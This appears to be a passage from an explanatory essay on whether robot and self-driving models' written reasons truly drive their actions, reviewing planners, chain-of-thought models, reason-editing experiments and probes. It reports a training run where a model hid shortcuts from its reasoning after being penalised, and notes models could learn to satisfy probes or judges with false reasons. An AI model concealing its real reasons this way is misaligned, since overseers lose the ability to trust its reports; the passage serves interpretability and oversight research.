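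*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner et al., 2023) examines a network that steers a mouse through mazes. The researchers found eleven groups of neurons that tracked the position of a piece of cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing these neurons' activations. But the cheese was only one of the network's goals. During training, the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner, and in new mazes the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Both goals fitted the training equally well, so the researchers could tell them apart only by putting the cheese elsewhere. Similarly, if a probe of OpenVLA is fitted to runs in which the robot pursues the task its instruction names, researchers can't tell from those runs whether the probe detects the instructed task or the pursued one.

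## How can a robot give reasons that are true of its network?

Engineers can use a probe to look for beliefs and goals in a trained network. They can instead build a robot that produces beliefs and goals in words or symbols as it works, or attribute to it beliefs and goals that fit its behaviour. With any of these methods, the robot might tell the user in the kitchen, "I'm going to the dishwasher to open it, because the door is closed." Whether this explanation is true of the robot depends on how the system produced it.

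### A planner above learned perception

One option is to use networks only for perception and leave the decision to a program that reasons with explicit rules. Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, in *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, describe a robot of this type that rearranges objects on a table. Its perception software extracts objects and their spatial relations from camera images. Whatever it finds with high enough probability becomes a statement that the planner can use, along with rules such as this one:

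impossible pickup(robot, A) if below(A, B)

The robot can't pick up an object that has another on top of it. In one scene, it had to put a ball on an orange block that had a blue block on it. When someone asked why it wanted to pick up the blue block first, it answered that the ball had to go on the orange block and the blue block was on top of that one. The robot can also trace a belief back through the rules and earlier beliefs that led to it, or do the same for an action it did not choose.

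Explaining rejected actions would help in the kitchen example. The belief-desire-intention agent described earlier couldn't mention that its hands were full, because its programmer had put the steps in the right order. A planner that works out the order itself needs a rule that the robot can't open a door with its hands full. The robot can then cite that rule when the user asks why it didn't go to the table first.

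The explanation is faithful because the planner chose the action using the same rules and statements that the explanation cites. Mota and colleagues report that explanations stayed accurate despite noisy sensing and movement. But the trace ends at the statement that the door is closed. It can't explain why the robot saw a closed door, or why it saw a cup where there was a bowl. To answer those questions, the engineer still has to study a network. The robot also learns some of its rules from experience, so it can faithfully report a rule that is wrong.

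Planners of this kind also need someone to supply the symbols. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) tries to reduce that work with learned skills that predict their own symbolic effects along with the movements. A planner can combine these skills, monitor their progress and replan if something goes wrong. The robot can then learn more of its behaviour, but the planner can't explain a predicted effect such as "the cup is in the gripper", because that prediction is another network output.

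### Writing the reasons before acting

A vision-language-action model can also write text before it moves. Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain-of-thought, in which the network reasons step by step in words and then produces an action. RT-H, another early system, first writes a short phrase for the next movement, such as "move arm forward". More recent designs vary what comes before the action. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how π0.5 makes a high-level decision one token at a time and then generates a stretch of movement all at once. CoT-VLA predicts images of the future scene instead of writing text, which makes its reasoning harder for a person to correct.

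Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe a network that writes a few sentences about the scene and the next step, then produces ten small movements. They split its output into two parts:

P(reasoning, actions | image, instruction) = P(reasoning | image, instruction) × P(actions | image, instruction, reasoning)

The last factor shows why this design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. When the network computes the actions, it has access to the image and the instruction as well as its written reasoning, so it could base the actions on the image and the instruction alone.

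Training a robot to imitate written reasoning seems to produce text that has little effect on its actions. Yin and colleagues had a large model write reasoning for key moments in recorded demonstrations, and a smaller one fill in the rest. After DeepThinkVLA had learned to imitate this text, a change in the conditions lowered its success rate by 32.0 percentage points, compared with 31.6 points for a similar robot that wrote no reasoning. Further training that rewarded completed tasks reduced DeepThinkVLA's loss to 24.4 points. Hiding the text from the network raised the loss to 27.7 points, so the text now had an effect, but only of about 3 points.

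### Editing the reason

A more direct test is to change the written reason and see whether the action changes to match. Zawalski and colleagues did this to correct their robot's mistakes. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting the robot's reasoning in response to human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

Trinh and colleagues ran a more controlled version on DeepThinkVLA. They used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the robot can identify its task only from words. They then replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning, or both, for example changing "stove" to "cream cheese box".

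| Instruction | Written reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning reversed more than half of the drop in success caused by the wrong instruction, and success rose on all ten tasks. This is good evidence that the actions depend on the text. But Trinh and colleagues predicted before the experiment that success would end up within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it remained 38 points below.

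*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same network and found almost no benefit from its reasoning. In 100 simulated runs, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. These differences could be due to chance. The edits changed about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text called for.

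They also compared what the robot wrote with what its fingers did next. When the text announced a grasp or a release, the fingers moved as announced in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. The first figure is low partly because of timing, since the robot may write "pick up the cream cheese" while its arm is still on the way there. But after the text announced a release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened, which timing doesn't explain.

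The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points in three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a fixed pattern does more to determine the goal. An experiment with 100 runs could miss an effect that small. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its reasoning mainly as a second copy of the instruction, which matters when nothing else identifies the object. What it writes about its grip or next step has little influence on what it does, although a user would take those sentences as its reasons.

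Other networks depend on their written reasoning to different degrees. Trinh and colleagues cite a study that paired written reasoning with instructions for a different task. One robot model, GraspVLA, did the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never did the task in the instruction.

Alpamayo 1.5, an open self-driving model from Nvidia, writes a short reason and then plans a path. In one scene, it was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but it wrote that it could go because the light for straight traffic was green. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this reason with text that identified the yellow arrow, the model planned to stop instead of driving on. They then used a second model to steer Alpamayo's text towards correct statements, which reduced collisions on difficult routes from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about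 what it was holding from 69% to 90%, but the model's success rate stayed between 78% and 79%.

Checking only whether the text and the action agree can mislead. Of the three driving models tested in *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ORION had the best agreement between its words and its driving, yet the text affected its driving regardless of what the words meant. The researchers took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This reduced the planned distance over three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had nearly the same effect (0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had about twice the effect (0.85 metres).

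Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its own text less often, partly because it kept writing that it should slow down after it had already slowed to a crawl. But the meaning of the text did affect its driving. On an empty road, text about a car ahead left it 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds, while text telling it to accelerate increased the distance it planned to cover. The effects may be smaller in normal use, because the simulator's pictures were unlike its training data and probably weakened its vision. The result also shows that a faithful reason can be a bad one, since a car that brakes on an empty road because its text mentions another car is acting on its stated reason.

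### Changing the cause

Editing the text tests the link between the reason and the action, but not whether the reason came from the scene. To test that, the engineer has to change the supposed cause and see whether both the reason and the action change. If the dishwasher door is already open, for example, the robot should no longer write that the door is shut, and it should go to the table. If it still writes "because the door is shut", it is probably repeating a sentence from its training.

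In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to pictures of 66 road scenes. The model's text responded appropriately to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its planned path did in 15.4%. In only 4.6% did both respond appropriately and the text correctly explain the path. In one scene, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. So even a model whose actions follow its edited reasons can fail to produce the right reason, or to act on it, when the situation is unusual. These scenes were especially unusual because the hazards were AI-generated, and another model judged the responses, so the exact percentages matter less than how low they are.

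*CausalDriveBench* (2026) extends this approach. It separates the objects that cause a car's behaviour from those that are merely prominent, then checks the model's answers and planned path when the scene changes.

These tests should also change things that the text never mentions. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which hints shifted language models' answers by up to 36% without appearing in the written reasoning. The robot's text about the door could likewise be accurate but omit the cause of its trip to the dishwasher, such as the time of day or the position of a chair.

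### Training a network to give better reasons

One way to make a robot's reasons match its actions is to reward it when they do. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) rewards a network for movements that fit the intentions and positions in its reasoning. According to Karnik and colleagues, *Do What You Say* (2025) keeps training unchanged and selects, from several candidate actions, one that follows the written plan. Selecting actions this way ensures that the plan affects what the robot does, but doesn't show that the plan reflects what the robot saw.

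Foutter and colleagues want the whole chain to hold together, from the scene to a description, a justification, a chosen manoeuvre and finally a path. They check five pairs of steps and give each a score R of 1 if the later step fits the earlier one and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the whole explanation is

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

so a single mismatch makes it zero. Rewarding a driving model for these matches raised the share of fully consistent explanations to 61%, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for accurate driving. On the painted hazards, it responded correctly with a matching explanation in 7.6% of cases. That is about five scenes, against three for Alpamayo 1.5, so the improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning in emergencies.

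They also prove that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A network that decides by working through the chain will pass all five checks, but so will one that decides directly from the image and also writes a coherent explanation.

Rewards and penalties can even make a model's stated reasons less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

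Rewarding consistency doesn't punish the model for admitting something, but it still relies on a judge who sees the text and the action and not the computation between them. A robot trained this way could learn to mention only causes that the judge finds convincing.

Written reasons are more trustworthy when the network can't do the task without them. Trinh and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues on language models, in which forcing a wrong step into necessary reasoning changed the final answer. Robots can probably do most kitchen tasks without written reasoning. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 91% of runs without any, so it can usually do the task without putting its real reasons into words.

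### Fitting reasons to behaviour from outside

Sometimes an auditor can't see inside the robot and gets no text from it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, build explanations from recordings of what an agent did. For the kitchen robot, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. A person chooses facts that describe each situation, such as "the door is shut" and "the robot is holding a cup". Each combination of facts is a state s.
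2. A program counts what the robot did in each state and what happened next. This gives an estimate of P(a, s′ | s), the probability that the robot takes action a and ends up in state s′.
3. The person proposes a desire, such as having the cups in the dishwasher.
4. The program estimates how likely the robot is to go on to fulfil that desire from each state. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, it attributes the intention to the robot.

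The robot can use the resulting graph to answer "why did you open the door?" by showing that opening it made loading the cups more likely. The auditor can also use the graph to measure coverage and reliability. Coverage, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat as part of interpretability, is how often the graph lets the auditor attribute an intention to the robot. Reliability is how often the robot then does what that intention implies. Suppose that with a threshold of 0.8, the auditor can attribute an intention 70% of the time and the robot fulfils it in 90% of those cases. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would make the attributions more reliable but leave more of the behaviour unexplained. The auditor can then examine the unexplained behaviour for a desire that nobody had thought of.

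This is the intentional stance with error rates, so people can judge how far to trust a prediction, which they couldn't do with any of the written reasons above. But the graph describes behaviour, so two robots that behave in the same way get the same explanation, whatever their networks compute. Recordings with the door open could distinguish a robot that keeps track of the door from one that copies people's usual order of work, but only if the person included the door among the facts, because the graph can't cite a fact that nobody put into it.

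### Purposes supplied by another model

*Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) aims to make a robot's network represent the purpose of its movements. Ordinary imitation teaches a robot which movement to make but not what the movement is for. In this method, a second model, the teacher, receives a video of each demonstrated movement together with the instruction, and infers what the movement was meant to achieve. The robot's network learns to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of that purpose in one of its own middle layers. It receives only the current image, the instruction and the robot's position. The teacher is used only during training.

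On four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of the robot model GR00T N1.7 from 64.3% to 84.7%. Giving the network the same extra capacity without the teacher's purposes didn't help, so the content of the training signal mattered.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the robot uses the purpose by replacing the relevant part of the representation, including its links to the expected result, with values from another run. The robot succeeded 84.5% of the time with values from the same task, 45.2% with values from a different task, and 1.0% with random noise. Inserting the representation of a later stage made the robot do things such as trying to put down an object it had never picked up. The robot's behaviour changed with the content of the purpose, which is much stronger evidence that it uses the purpose than a fluent sentence would be.

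It is less clear whose purpose it is. The teacher had no access to the demonstrators' reasons, but it did have a record of how each movement turned out. If the demonstrators opened the dishwasher first from habit, the teacher might still have described this as making room for the cups. The robot would then have learned a plausible interpretation of someone else's habit. On the account of use that Chalmers describes, the purpose could still become the robot's own if the robot acts in whatever way serves it. But the robot succeeded nearly half the time when it was given the wrong task's purpose, so other information must also guide its movements. The design allows this because, although information about the scene had to pass through the purpose in half of the training updates, the network can also use that information directly in normal operation.

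### Checking the stated reason against the activations

For each of these designs, an engineer with access to the network can check something that the explanation alone can't settle.

| Design | What it can offer in the kitchen | What to check inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Planner above perception | The rule about full hands and the statement that the door is shut | What made the perception network report a shut door |
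| Written reasoning | "The door is shut, so I will open it first" | Whether the network represents the door as shut, and whether an unmentioned cause drives the action |
| Policy graph | Opening the door usually leads to loaded cups | Whether any internal state follows the attributed intention |
| Purposes from a teacher | An internal state that resembles "open the dishwasher for the cups" | Whether that state changes when the door is already open |

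The robot with a planner is the easiest to check, because the engineer has to explain only one classification and can look at the door to see whether it was right. Patching activations from a picture of an open door into the perception network would show which parts of the network the classification depends on. If the network relies on a reflection on the door, the engineer knows what to fix.

If a robot writes out its reasoning, a probe for the state of the door can show whether the text disagrees with the network's activations. If the robot writes that the door is shut, but the probe reads "open" and the robot goes to the table, the text was probably not the reason. Activations are most useful for finding causes that the text omits, as in Google's training run. The engineer could probe for a low battery, change that information inside the network and see whether the robot takes a different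 route. For a language model, the Jacobian lens might show "battery" even if the word never appears in the reasoning, though it is uncertain how well this would work for a network that outputs movements.

A policy graph could in turn improve the probes. The goal probes tested on OpenVLA were trained without examples of the robot pursuing a task other than the instructed one. An engineer could use a graph to find such runs and add them to the training data. The labels would still come from the robot's behaviour, so the engineer would also have to change the network's internal state and check whether the robot's aim changes.

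These checks work only if training does not target them. If engineers penalised the robot whenever a probe disagreed with its written reasons, the network could learn to make the probe agree with them while the reasons remained false.
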